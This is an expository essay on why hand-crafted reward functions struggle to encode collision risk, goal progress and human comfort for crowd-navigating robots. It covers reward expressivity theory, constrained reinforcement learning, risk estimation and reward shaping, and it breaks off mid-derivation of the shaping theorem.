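# Why hand-crafted reward functions struggle to encode collision risk, progress toward a goal and human comfort

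## What a hand-crafted reward contains, and what is said to be missing from it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It does this thousands or millions of times, usually in a simulator, and shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. A hand-crafted reward function is a formula, written by a person, that calculates the reward. Engineers use such formulas to train self-driving cars and robots that move among pedestrians. They try to include common knowledge about how to move around people, such as keeping clear of them, getting to the destination and not frightening anyone. How much of that knowledge a formula can express is disputed.

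An agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. One run from start to finish, with all its situations and actions, is a trajectory. The quantity that the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A value function gives the expected return from any situation onward under a given policy.

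The discount affects behaviour by making later rewards worth less. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, trained a robot to cross a crowd with a γ of 0.9, raised to the power of the elapsed time multiplied by the robot's preferred speed. For a robot that prefers one metre per second, an arrival bonus of 1 is worth 0.35 now if it is ten seconds away and 0.28 if it is twelve seconds away. The discount therefore encourages the robot to hurry, even though the reward has no explicit term for doing so.

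Because the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, a reward that looks sensible at every step can favour absurd behaviour over a whole run. The documentation of highway-env, a driving simulator that Farama hosts, forbids negative rewards for this reason. A car that can expect only penalties may get a higher total by crashing early, since the crash ends the penalties.

The reward is also the agent's only description of the task. A formula with no penalty for driving between two people in conversation gives the agent no reason to avoid doing so. Designers rely on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that for any behaviour one might want, some reward signal would lead an agent to learn it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (David Abel and colleagues, 2021) describes this hypothesis as the backdrop to the whole field.

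### A reward in four terms

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Transformable Gaussian Reward Function for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the rewards of recent crowd-navigation papers into four types: for reaching the destination, for colliding with people, for distance from people and for distance from the destination. A recent example has all four. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, trained a wheeled robot that senses its surroundings with a laser scanner. Its reward has these terms:

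- An arrival bonus of 1, when the robot comes within its own radius of the goal. This stands for the plain fact that the errand is the point.
- A collision penalty of 0.5 for touching a person and 0.05 for touching an object. People matter more than furniture, here by a factor of ten.
- A discomfort penalty when the nearest person is less than 0.2 m away. At a distance of d metres it is (0.2 − d) × 0.25 / 2 per step, where 0.25 is the length of a step in seconds. It stands for two pieces of knowledge at once, that people dislike closeness and that closeness is risky.
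- A progress term with a weight of 0.03, for reducing the distance to the goal. Getting nearer is usually a good sign.

A small further penalty discourages fast turning.

The constants determine how heavily each term weighs against the others. At 10 cm from a person, the discomfort penalty is 0.1 × 0.25 / 2, or 0.0125 per step, which comes to 0.05 per second at four steps a second. Van Der Meer and colleagues describe the progress term in words, without a formula. If it counts the metres by which the distance to the goal shrank, one metre of progress adds 0.03, and one second at 10 cm cancels about 1.7 metres of progress. The penalty for that second equals the penalty for bumping into a wall, leaving aside any reward the robot loses if the bump ends the run. The penalty for touching a person is ten times as large. Since only the nearest person enters the formula, a robot 10 cm from one pedestrian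 receives the same discomfort penalty as a robot 10 cm from each of five.

With these constants and the discount from *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, a robot ten seconds from its goal earns a higher return by spending one second 10 cm from somebody, without touching anyone, than by taking a detour that adds two seconds. That may be the right choice in a busy station and the wrong one in a hospital corridor, but the formula has no input that distinguishes the two places.

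The 0.2 m threshold appears in Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (a different Chen and a different Liu), as a margin between any two moving agents. The 2018 paper took over the reward and wrote of "uncomfortable distances". By 2026 the same number was called a "social discomfort distance". The value stayed the same, but what had been a clearance between machines was now described in terms of human feelings. Van Der Meer and colleagues use a different threshold when they test the robot. Their task metric for social behaviour (a measure of success that the designer cares about, as distinct from the reward used in training) is the share of the trajectory that the robot spends more than 0.5 m from everyone. Being between 0.2 and 0.5 m from someone therefore counts against the robot in the test but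 was not penalised in training.

The 2016 formula also shows how one wrong sign can reverse the effect of a reward term. As printed, it has a minus sign where the 2018 version has a plus, so the penalty grows as the robot backs away, from 0.1 at contact to almost 0.2 at the edge of the zone. This is surely a misprint, since the surrounding text describes penalising agents for getting too close.

Other designers keep the four terms but choose quite different numbers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, give 10 for arrival, −20 for a collision, 10 × (d − 0.25) for each step at a distance d of less than 0.25 m from a person, and 4 per metre of progress, with a small penalty for each step. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number scales every return equally and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged,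 so only the ratios between rewards matter. These are easiest to compare in metres of progress.

| Event | Van Der Meer and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | +33 m | +2.5 m |
| Collision with a person | −17 m | −5 m |
| One step at 10 cm from a person | −0.42 m | −0.38 m |

The two teams give nearly the same penalty for a step spent too close to a person, though a step may not last equally long in both simulators. Their collision penalties differ much more: hitting a person loses half the reward for arriving in one paper and twice that reward in the other. The papers address the same kind of task and appeared within weeks of each other.

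### More terms, and knowledge kept elsewhere

Some hand-crafted rewards go beyond these four terms. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) subtracts 0.25 whenever the robot breaks the rule in force, which is to keep either to the left or to the right of pedestrians. *Robot Navigation with Entity-Based Collision Avoidance using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets the collision penalty for each kind of person by how predictable they are and how much harm a collision would do. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) gives each kind of person a separate discomfort distance.

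*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) describes the most elaborate of these attempts. Its discomfort penalty grows with the robot's speed. Its collision penalty roughly reflects fault. The penalty is 50 if the robot drove into somebody in plain view ahead of it, but only 3.5 if the person walked into a stopped robot or came at it from the side or from behind. The robot is also rewarded for yielding, which means standing still while a person is within 1.5 m in front of it, and the reward is larger the closer the person is.

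Terms of this kind interact. Suppose a person keeps standing 60 cm in front of the stationary robot. The yielding reward is 0.06 per step and the time penalty is 0.02, so the robot gains 0.04 per step by doing nothing. Over a full run of 500 steps it gains 20, before discounting, which is more than the penalty of 9 for running out of time. Waiting is a worse choice only because the robot forgoes the rewards for progress and arrival. Vaglio and colleagues report smooth and considerate driving on a real robot, so this loophole may never have mattered in practice. They chose the weights through preliminary training runs to balance the sizes of the terms.

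Designers can also build in knowledge outside the reward. Van Der Meer and colleagues first trained their policy to imitate an existing route planner, so that it could already head for a goal before it received any reward. They also used the latest laser scan to limit the available actions, so that the robot would not steer into fixed obstacles. In their tests, a simple network without this limit hit an obstacle in 12.6% of runs. With the limit and a new way of representing actions, the figure was 1.5%. Avoiding walls was easy to encode as a restriction, whether or not it works as a penalty, so a shortcoming in the reward does not always carry over to the finished robot.

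### The claim

Kim and colleagues write that it is hard to craft rewards that include general prior knowledge, such as progress relative to the destination and the "apprehension of collision risks" from closeness to people. They attribute this difficulty to "various environmental and psychological factors", which make it "impossible to express knowledge simply through mathematical formulations".

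These sentences come from a review of related work. Kim and colleagues do not list the factors or support the claim with a proof, experiment or citation. Shortly afterwards, they credit existing distance penalties with integrating prior knowledge about discomfort, in line with proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another, which Edward Hall began. They then propose their own formula, a bell-shaped penalty around people. The passage is best read as a hypothesis that many in the field would recognise, and it needs to be clarified before evidence can test it.

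One difficulty is that "apprehension" can mean either grasping a risk or fearing it. Collision risk is the probability that a collision will happen, given how everyone goes on to act. Perceived danger is how dangerous the situation feels to a person in it. A robot that comes fast round a blind corner is a collision risk to someone who feels no danger. A robot that charges at people but always stops half a metre short may have a collision risk near zero, but people would still feel in danger around it.

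Collision risk depends on what people do next. Shen and colleagues tested a standard rule-based navigation method in a simulated crowd of 20. The robot collided in 3% of runs when pedestrians who could see it responded to it with an average probability of 0.7, and in 22% when that probability was 0.3. A penalty based only on distance would be the same whether or not a pedestrian was about to step aside.

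Perceived danger depends on the person, and distance is again the usual substitute for it. *KinematicRL* (2026) calls interpersonal distance a "practical geometric surrogate for human comfort". In *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, a survey of more than 100 works, Kabir and Mysorewala (2025) define comfort as people's perception of safety and ease, yet the comfort metrics they found in use mostly record how closely or how often the robot approaches someone. Only 27% of the papers reported comfort or intrusion measures, while 57% reported collision rate. A single distance term thus represents both collision risk and comfort during training, and a second distance measure often represents comfort in testing.

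The other difficulty is what "impossible" covers. At least three different claims would fit the sentence:

1. No formula exists. Nothing one could compute from the robot's situation would rank its behaviour as a sensible person would.
2. A formula exists, but people cannot write it.
3. People can write it, but agents learn badly from it.

Taken literally, the claim that no formula exists is too strong, because it would also rule out reward models. A reward model is a trained network that supplies the reward in place of a written formula, but it is still a mathematical function, with a great many numbers that nobody chose by hand. Kim and colleagues say that methods in which people supply the rewards pass on prior knowledge, and their own remedy is a formula with three adjustable numbers. When they write "simply", they may mean that no short formula will do.

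The claim that people cannot write the formula is about designers, and it could be true because their knowledge is tacit or because the weights are hard to judge by intuition. Few people could say whether a second at 10 cm should cancel the reward for 1.7 metres of progress or for 17. Elsewhere in the paper, Kim and colleagues complain of this difficulty with weights in an earlier reward, where one penalty for getting in people's way was nine times the other. They say the robot avoided the larger penalty by incurring the smaller one, and so intruded on people and hit them.

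A reward function can be hard to learn from even when it describes the task correctly. A reward of 1 for arriving without a collision and 0 otherwise describes many errands quite well, but an untrained robot in a crowd may almost never arrive, and until it does, every policy it tries scores 0. Van Der Meer and colleagues give this as their reason for starting with imitation. Designers add progress terms and discomfort penalties partly to give the robot useful feedback early in training, and may include one without believing that it describes what people want.

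## Mathematical results on what a sum of rewards can express

Whether a reward formula exists for a task is a mathematical question once both terms are defined. In the standard theory, the formula is a Markov reward, a number that depends only on the robot's current situation, or state, and its current action. The reward hypothesis, as the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated it, holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

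If the goal is one particular policy, the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reward of +1 when the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. A designer who could write this would already know the right action in every situation and wouldn't need training. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, add that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so a useful reward must also rank the mediocre policies correctly. For example, a robot's reward should rank a policy that makes it late above one that makes it dangerous.

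### Conditions on preferences

A more demanding version treats a goal as a set of preferences between runs, including runs with uncertain outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such preferences amount to maximising the expected value of some number, the utility, exactly when they meet four conditions. For a robot that passes people, the conditions come to this:

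- **Completeness.** The designer can rank any two runs or call them equally good, even if one frightens a child and the other delays a nurse.
- **Transitivity.** A designer who prefers a wide berth to a brief stop, and a brief stop to a squeeze, also prefers the wide berth to the squeeze.
- **Independence.** A designer who prefers the wide berth to the squeeze still does so if there is a 50% chance that the corridor is closed and the robot goes home either way.
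- **Continuity.** Prompt arrival is better than late arrival, which is better than a collision. At some collision probability, a gamble between prompt arrival and a collision is exactly as good as arriving late for certain.

Continuity implies that driving is preferable to staying parked if the chance of a crash is small enough. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) uses a toy case in which a safe drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the parked car's. The two returns are equal at one crash in six trips. A designer who would accept no more than one crash in 10,000 trips has to set the return for a crash at about −100,000.

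Some people would deny that any break-even point exists when injuries are at stake. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that with one "infinitely bad" outcome, no single number can represent such preferences, but a pair of numbers can. The agent compares the probability of safety first and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. A robot that followed this rule literally would never leave its charging station if moving added any collision risk at all. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals which allow no trade-off may be uncommon in practice. For a delivery robot, continuity looks like the better assumption, although it is unpleasant to weigh injuries against other rewards.

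Completeness is also disputed. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the conditions exclude goals whose values are incomparable. Some human values may be incomparable, but a robot must act at every step. If the designer doesn't rank two options, some default in the software will determine which one the robot takes.

The four conditions yield a utility for whole runs. To turn it into rewards for steps, one can pay the agent the change in utility that each step brings, and the payments then add up to the utility of the run. As Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, calculating such a reward may take a complete memory of the past. For a reward that depends on the current step alone they add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a step, and let A and B be two ways in which the run might continue. In terms of utility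 u, the condition is:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting t in front of both continuations may shrink the difference between them, but by the same factor γ(t) for every A and B. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there are a step reward r and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). Their paper comes with a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean. The discount can vary from step to step, whereas most robot papers use a fixed γ.

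Suppose the robot has just brushed past somebody. Under the fifth condition, the brush may reduce the importance of everything that follows, but only by the same factor. If the brush leaves the person nervous, so that a second one matters more relative to being late, the condition fails unless the state records the first brush.

Theorists are still adjusting these conditions. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the first four only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. The theory can then cover training methods that reward a policy for varying its actions.

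### Tasks that no reward on single steps can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. If both of these policies are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in each state, so all four possible policies are optimal, including the two that the designer wanted to rule out.

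The same structure appears when a robot passes two people in a corridor and the designer wants it to keep to the same side both times, but does not mind which. Suppose the reward is *a* for passing the first person on the left and *b* on the right, and *c* for passing the second person on the left and *d* on the right. The consistent policies earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the inconsistent ones earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Each pair adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the two consistent policies cannot both beat the two inconsistent ones. The designer can therefore reward keeping left or keeping right, but not keeping to the same side whichever it is. Discounting does not change this, because it multiplies *c* and *d* by the same factor.

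This can be fixed by including in the state the side on which the robot passed the first person. The reward can then be 1 when the robot passes the second person on the same side. Bowling and colleagues trace the original failure to their fifth condition and cite later work by Abel's team that resolves it with a larger state.

Abel's team also drew random sets of acceptable policies in very small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers do not pick policies at random, so these results give little indication of how often a sensible task has no suitable reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the theorem as if it held in any finite environment, but it does not hold in an environment with one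 state and two actions, where a reward of 1 for each acceptable action expresses every possible set.

Skalse and Abate studied three families of tasks closer to what a robot designer might ask for, and looked for rewards that rank all policies as the designer would. In the multi-objective family, the designer gives each policy separate scores, for example for punctuality and for each pedestrian's comfort. A Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the scores. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out "make the least comfortable pedestrian as comfortable as possible" and "be punctual, provided that comfort reaches a set level".

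In a risk-sensitive task, the average return is not all that matters. A cautious designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution by applying a curved function to the total return. Skalse and Abate proved that no second Markov reward can reproduce the effect of that function, because if its return ranks all runs as the first reward's return does, then its return is only a rescaled and shifted copy of the first. The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5 and covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. Exceptions exist in environments where only some sequences can occur.

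Modal tasks concern what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. One example is that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point. A robot among people might always have to be able to get out of somebody's way. A designer with a full map of a building can penalise entering its dead ends, so a suitable reward exists for each building, but no single Markov reward works for all buildings. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* contains a related theorem that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and yet no reward that suits them all. Of all these limits, this one matters most in practice, because engineers write a reward once and then send the robot to places they have never seen.

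### Judging an encounter by its worst moment

Suppose the discomfort a robot causes as it approaches a person is scored from 0 to 1 at each step. One approach scores 0.9 at one step and 0 at the rest, while another scores 0.1 at ten steps and 0 at the rest. A reward that subtracts the discomfort at each step totals −0.9 for the first and −1.0 for the second, before discounting, so it ranks the first higher. A person who judges an approach by its worst moment would rank the first lower, because 0.9 is far worse than 0.1.

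Raising the penalty to a higher power may be enough for short encounters, but no power is steep enough for every length. Squaring it changes the totals to −0.81 and −0.10, but 82 moments of 0.1 would total −0.82, and the single fright would again score higher. Cubing delays the reversal until 730 moments.

The fifth condition fails here because no single value of γ works. After a moment of 0.9, a later moment of 0.5 leaves the peak unchanged, so γ for the first moment would have to be 0. If the later moment is 1.0 instead, it raises the peak by 0.1 rather than the 1.0 it would add on its own, so γ would have to be 0.1.

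To repair the reward, the designer adds the highest discomfort so far, m, to the state. After each step the new maximum m′ is the larger of m and the current discomfort, and the robot receives −(m′ − m):

| Step | Discomfort | m | m′ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

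The rewards add up to −0.9, the negative of the peak, because each intermediate maximum cancels out. Under this reward, the single fright receives a total of −0.9 and the ten mild moments together receive −0.1.

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, give this construction for maxima and several other functions of a run, and prove that every policy keeps the expected return it had under the original objective. They tested it on a simulated lunar lander penalised for its top speed. Agents trained with the running maximum consistently reached a better compromise between landing well and limiting top speed than agents that were penalised for their squared speed at every step. Abel and Ho mention work from 2025 that adds similar information to the state for goals such as keeping a total within a range.

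The rewards in the plain version add up to the peak only if the agent does not discount them. With a γ of 0.9 per step, a fright of 0.9 that comes after ten steps counts as only 0.31. *To the Max* (2024) explains that the best action depends on the maximum so far, so the policy must also have access to m. Once the robot has given somebody a fright of 0.9, it receives no penalty for further frights of 0.8, even if other people suffer them. A separate maximum for each person would at least protect the others, but it would make the state larger. Experiments must determine whether people judge encounters by the worst moment, but a formula can account for this if they do.

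### At most one collision in 10,000 trips

A safety limit concerns a probability, so no single trip can show whether the robot meets it. Designers commonly replace the limit with a collision penalty of fixed weight. To see what goes wrong, suppose that the robot can spend x extra seconds per trip on being careful, and that this lowers its collision risk to

p = p₀e^(−x/L)

where p₀ is the risk without extra care and L is the number of seconds that cuts the risk by a factor of about 2.7. If a collision costs as much as w seconds of delay, the robot minimises x + wp, and the minimum lies at p = L/w.

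In a wide hall, where the robot can easily steer around people, L might be 1 second, and a weight of 10,000 produces a collision risk of 1 in 10,000 trips. In a narrow corridor, where the robot has to wait for people to pass, L might be 5 seconds, and the same weight produces a risk of 5 in 10,000. A weight of 50,000 would bring the corridor down to the limit of 1 in 10,000, but it would also reduce the risk in the hall to a fifth of that limit and make every trip there 1.6 seconds slower.

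Sometimes no weight on collisions makes a robot choose the quickest policy that meets a safety limit. A robot might have only two policies, a fast one that collides on 3 trips in 10,000 and a slow one that never collides but takes 20 seconds longer. If the limit is 1 collision in 10,000 trips, the quickest way to meet it is to drive fast on a random third of trips. But the robot always drives fast if the weight is below about 67,000 and always drives slowly if it is above. At the threshold, all mixtures of the two policies score the same, so no weight singles out the best one. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, prove this with a small problem: minimise cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. The answer is x = arcsin ε, but for any c, minimising cos x + c sin x leads to one end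 of the interval or the other.

Constrained reinforcement learning states the limit directly. The agent maximises its return from progress and comfort, subject to a collision probability of at most 0.0001. A common technique, the Lagrangian method, still uses a penalty weight, λ, but adjusts it during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(p − 0.0001))

Here p is the measured collision rate and η sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises while the robot collides too often and falls while it is safer than necessary. If training goes well, λ settles near 10,000 in the hall and near 50,000 in the corridor, and nobody has to guess either number. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a neural network that had to have half its connections removed. Finding an acceptable fixed weight took seven training runs, whereas a constrained method can take only one. Their evidence comes from deep learning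 in general, not from robots, but *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) also proposes constraints as a more direct way to specify an agent's behaviour.

Bowling and colleagues show with an abstract example that a limit of this kind breaks the independence condition. In robot terms, suppose a fast policy has 2 collisions in 10,000 trips and a slow one has 1. Only the slow one meets the limit, so the designer prefers it. If the robot stays parked on half of all days, both policies meet the limit on average, and the designer prefers the fast one. This could mean that the limit is not a coherent goal, or that independence is too strict for rules about averages. Either way, an engineer can train a robot to obey the limit, and can set a separate limit for each kind of day to prevent quiet days from offsetting collisions on busier ones.

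A robot that meets the limit during training in simulation may exceed it in a real building. Showing with 95% confidence that its collision rate is below 1 in 10,000 trips requires about 30,000 trips in a row without a collision.

### Whether a formula exists

These results offer limited support for the claim that no formula exists. Remembering which side the robot chose resolves the corridor example, remembering the worst moment so far resolves the peak-discomfort example, and a constraint handles the collision limit. These additions do not cover everything, since modal tasks still require knowledge of the particular building, and *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a proof that even rewards with several components cannot express every task. But Kim and colleagues complained about progress and the apprehension of collision risks,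 and none of the theorems identifies either as inexpressible.

The theorems also assume that somebody already has preferences. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that turns preferences into a reward. It is fast relative to the number of possible steps, but it needs a ranking of all those steps and a break-even probability for each. A crude laser scanner with ten beams, each registering one of ten distances, can produce ten billion readings, and the algorithm needs a rank and a probability for every combination of reading and action. No designer can supply that many. Most of the practical difficulty is in extrapolating from a few judgements to all the rest, which designers usually do with a handful of terms and weights.

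## Why risk and progress are predictions, and what shaping theory guarantees

Collision risk and progress depend on what happens later in the run, so a robot has to predict them. Both can be defined exactly with short equations, but these can be very hard to solve. Most designers extrapolate from distances, because a robot can measure them. A laser scanner gives the distance to the nearest person, and a map gives the straight-line distance to the goal.

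### Collision risk as a value function

In *Real-time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk*, Wulfe, Hartong-Redden and colleagues (2018) estimated the risk of a highway crash using methods from reinforcement learning. They defined a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. Because a collision ends the run, the undiscounted return is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not. The value function for this reward, which is the expected return, is therefore the probability of a crash.

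Every value function satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value of a situation to the values of the situations that can follow it. For collision risk the equation is:

risk(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × risk(s′)

The sum covers every situation s′ that could follow s, and P(s′ | s) is the probability that s′ comes next. The risk is 1 in a collision and 0 once the run has ended without one. The probabilities depend on the robot's policy and on what everyone nearby does.

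Suppose a person steps out from behind a blind corner on one pass in ten. A robot that takes the corner at full speed hits that person with probability 0.2, and a robot that slows down does so with probability 0.01. Just before the corner, the collision risk is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for the fast robot and 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 for the slow one. If both have been travelling at the same speed up to that point, their sensors give identical readings, and the twentyfold difference in risk comes entirely from what they do next.

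This makes a hand-written risk penalty circular. The right penalty for nearing the corner depends on how the trained policy will steer the robot around it, and that policy depends on the penalty. Learning algorithms handle this kind of circularity by alternating between estimating values and improving the policy. A designer who fixes the formula before training has to guess what policy will result.

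Other people's behaviour matters more the further ahead one predicts. Wulfe and colleagues simulated 70,000 vehicle trajectories 100 times each, with drivers who differed in aggressiveness and attentiveness. As the prediction horizon grew, these traits became more informative about rear-end collisions, relative to the best predictor. The trend comes from simulated drivers because real crashes, at about two per million vehicle miles in the United States, are too rare to supply the data. It is still what one would expect, since position and speed largely determine what happens in the next second, but drivers' traits have more time to affect the outcome over ten seconds.

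Pedestrians also respond to the robot itself. *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model* (2025) compared robots that met a simulated pedestrian head-on, where two people sometimes keep dodging to the same side. Two trained robots followed almost the same path, but the small difference strongly affected how much the pedestrian did to reduce the risk it perceived. *Finding the Easy Way Through* (2025), which describes a planner that steers robots through gaps in a crowd, states that the true collision probability of two agents who react to each other is difficult to estimate. Estimating it would require predicting the person's movement and planning the robot's route together.

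### The freezing robot

Planners that ignore how people react to the robot can fail badly. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the freezing robot problem, in which the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe once a crowd is complex enough, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

If a robot is unsure where each person will be in five seconds, the areas it has to avoid can grow until they fill the room and leave it no path. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that this problem persists even if the robot knows each person's path perfectly. People get through crowds by adjusting to one another, so a group walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder would readily make a gap for it, but their predicted paths don't include one.

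Trautman tested this in a university dining hall at lunchtime, over 488 runs. At densities close to one person per square metre, a planner that expected people to make room performed about as well as a human operator with a remote control. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Both planners worked from forecasts and did not learn from rewards, so the experiment is evidence only about risk estimates. But a penalty based on forecasts that leave out cooperation would have the same flaw, because it would deter the robot from entering a gap that people were about to open.

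Researchers have written several other equations for risk, and each needs some assumption about other people. *Recovery RL* (2020) discounts later violations of a safety rule. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) uses no probabilities and defines a situation as unsafe if it is unsafe now or leads to an unsafe one later. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a safety margin, which could be the clearance from the nearest person. It computes the smallest future margin when the agent tries to keep the margin large and a "disturbance" tries to shrink it. Treating pedestrians as a worst-case disturbance would bring back the freezing robot problem, since hardly any route through a crowd is safe if the robot assumes people will try to collide with it.

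### Estimating risk after training

Risk depends on the policy, so one way to avoid the circularity is to train the policy first and measure its risk afterwards. Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026), in *DUGM-R*, did this with a small wheeled robot. Its hand-crafted reward gave 4 per metre of progress and −100 for a collision, with penalties for clearances below 1.2 m and for any decrease in clearance. They then froze the policy, recorded 50,000 runs and trained a network to predict from the robot's observations whether a collision would follow within about four seconds.

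The network's score varied with the robot's speed and direction even at the same position. On runs held back from training, the chosen threshold flagged 90% of the situations that led to a collision and 1.1% of those that did not. Many of the collisions were therefore foreseeable from data the robot already had.

Feng and colleagues used the score to hand control to a second policy whenever the risk was high. In 90 runs in a simulated hospital, collisions fell from 23 to 12, while runs that ended without arrival or collision rose from 5 to 9. On a real robot, collisions fell from 5 to 1 in 24 runs. The second policy had its own training and clearance penalties, so the risk estimate alone does not explain the improvement. The remaining collisions do not prove that the original formula was wrong, since training may have failed to find the best policy for it. The experiment does show that a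 computer can estimate collision risk well enough to be useful, at least for a fixed policy among people who behave like those in the simulator.

### The distance still to travel

Progress has a similar equation. If nothing moves, the true distance from a place s to the goal is:

distance(s) = the smallest value of [length of the step to s′ + distance(s′)]

Here s′ ranges over the places within one step of s, and the distance at the goal is 0. When people are around, the useful quantity is the expected time to reach the goal, and the equation includes the probabilities of being delayed.

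Straight-line distance solves the equation for an empty room. Suppose instead that the robot is in a dead end, inside a U-shaped wall, with the goal 2 m straight ahead on the other side of the closed end. The arms of the U are 3 m long, and the robot moves in steps of 1 m along a grid. It has to go back 3 m, sideways 1 m, forwards 5 m and 1 m back across to the goal, so the true distance is 10 m. On the way, the straight-line distance rises from 2 m to 5.1 m, and a progress term based on it shows no net progress until the eighth of the ten steps.

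Roboticists met this problem long before reinforcement learning was common in their field. Khatib (1986) observed that engineers had traditionally treated collision avoidance as a high-level planning problem, and proposed handling much of it with an artificial potential field. The goal attracts the robot, obstacles repel it, and the robot follows the combined force, which can be calculated quickly enough to use while moving. Inside a U-shaped wall, however, the goal pulls the robot into the dead end, the wall pushes it back, and the robot stops where the two forces cancel. This point is a local minimum, where every small move raises the potential even though the potential is lower elsewhere.

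Harmonic functions remove these traps. In a harmonic function, the value at each free point is the average of the values around it, so no free point can be lower than all its neighbours. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* (1992) used them to eliminate local minima even in cluttered spaces, provided that the robot knows the environment. If the function is set to 1 on obstacles and 0 at the goal, its value at each point is the probability that a robot wandering at random from there hits an obstacle before it reaches the goal. This is because a robot that is equally likely to move in any direction has a risk at each point equal to the average of the risks at the neighbouring points. This potential is therefore the solution to a prediction problem, and computing it requires a map of the whole space.

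In a mapped building with no people, measuring progress toward a goal isn't seriously difficult. A standard search starts at the goal, labels the neighbouring squares 1, their neighbours 2, and so on, until every square has its true distance. A reward function can look up these distances at every step, even though no short formula gives them. The claim that knowledge cannot be put into mathematics is therefore wrong for progress past fixed walls. Progress through a crowd is much harder to measure because people move and react.

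### The shaping theorem

A designer who can't solve these equations can still add hints to the reward to help the robot learn faster, which is called reward shaping. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an early attempt that went wrong. The agent had to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal, and at first it was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not penalised for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around the starting point, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none on the part that headed away.

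Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that cannot go wrong in this way. The designer gives every situation s a score Φ(s), the potential. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through the situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted hints add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

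The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so do γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term except the last. A run of T steps leaves only:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

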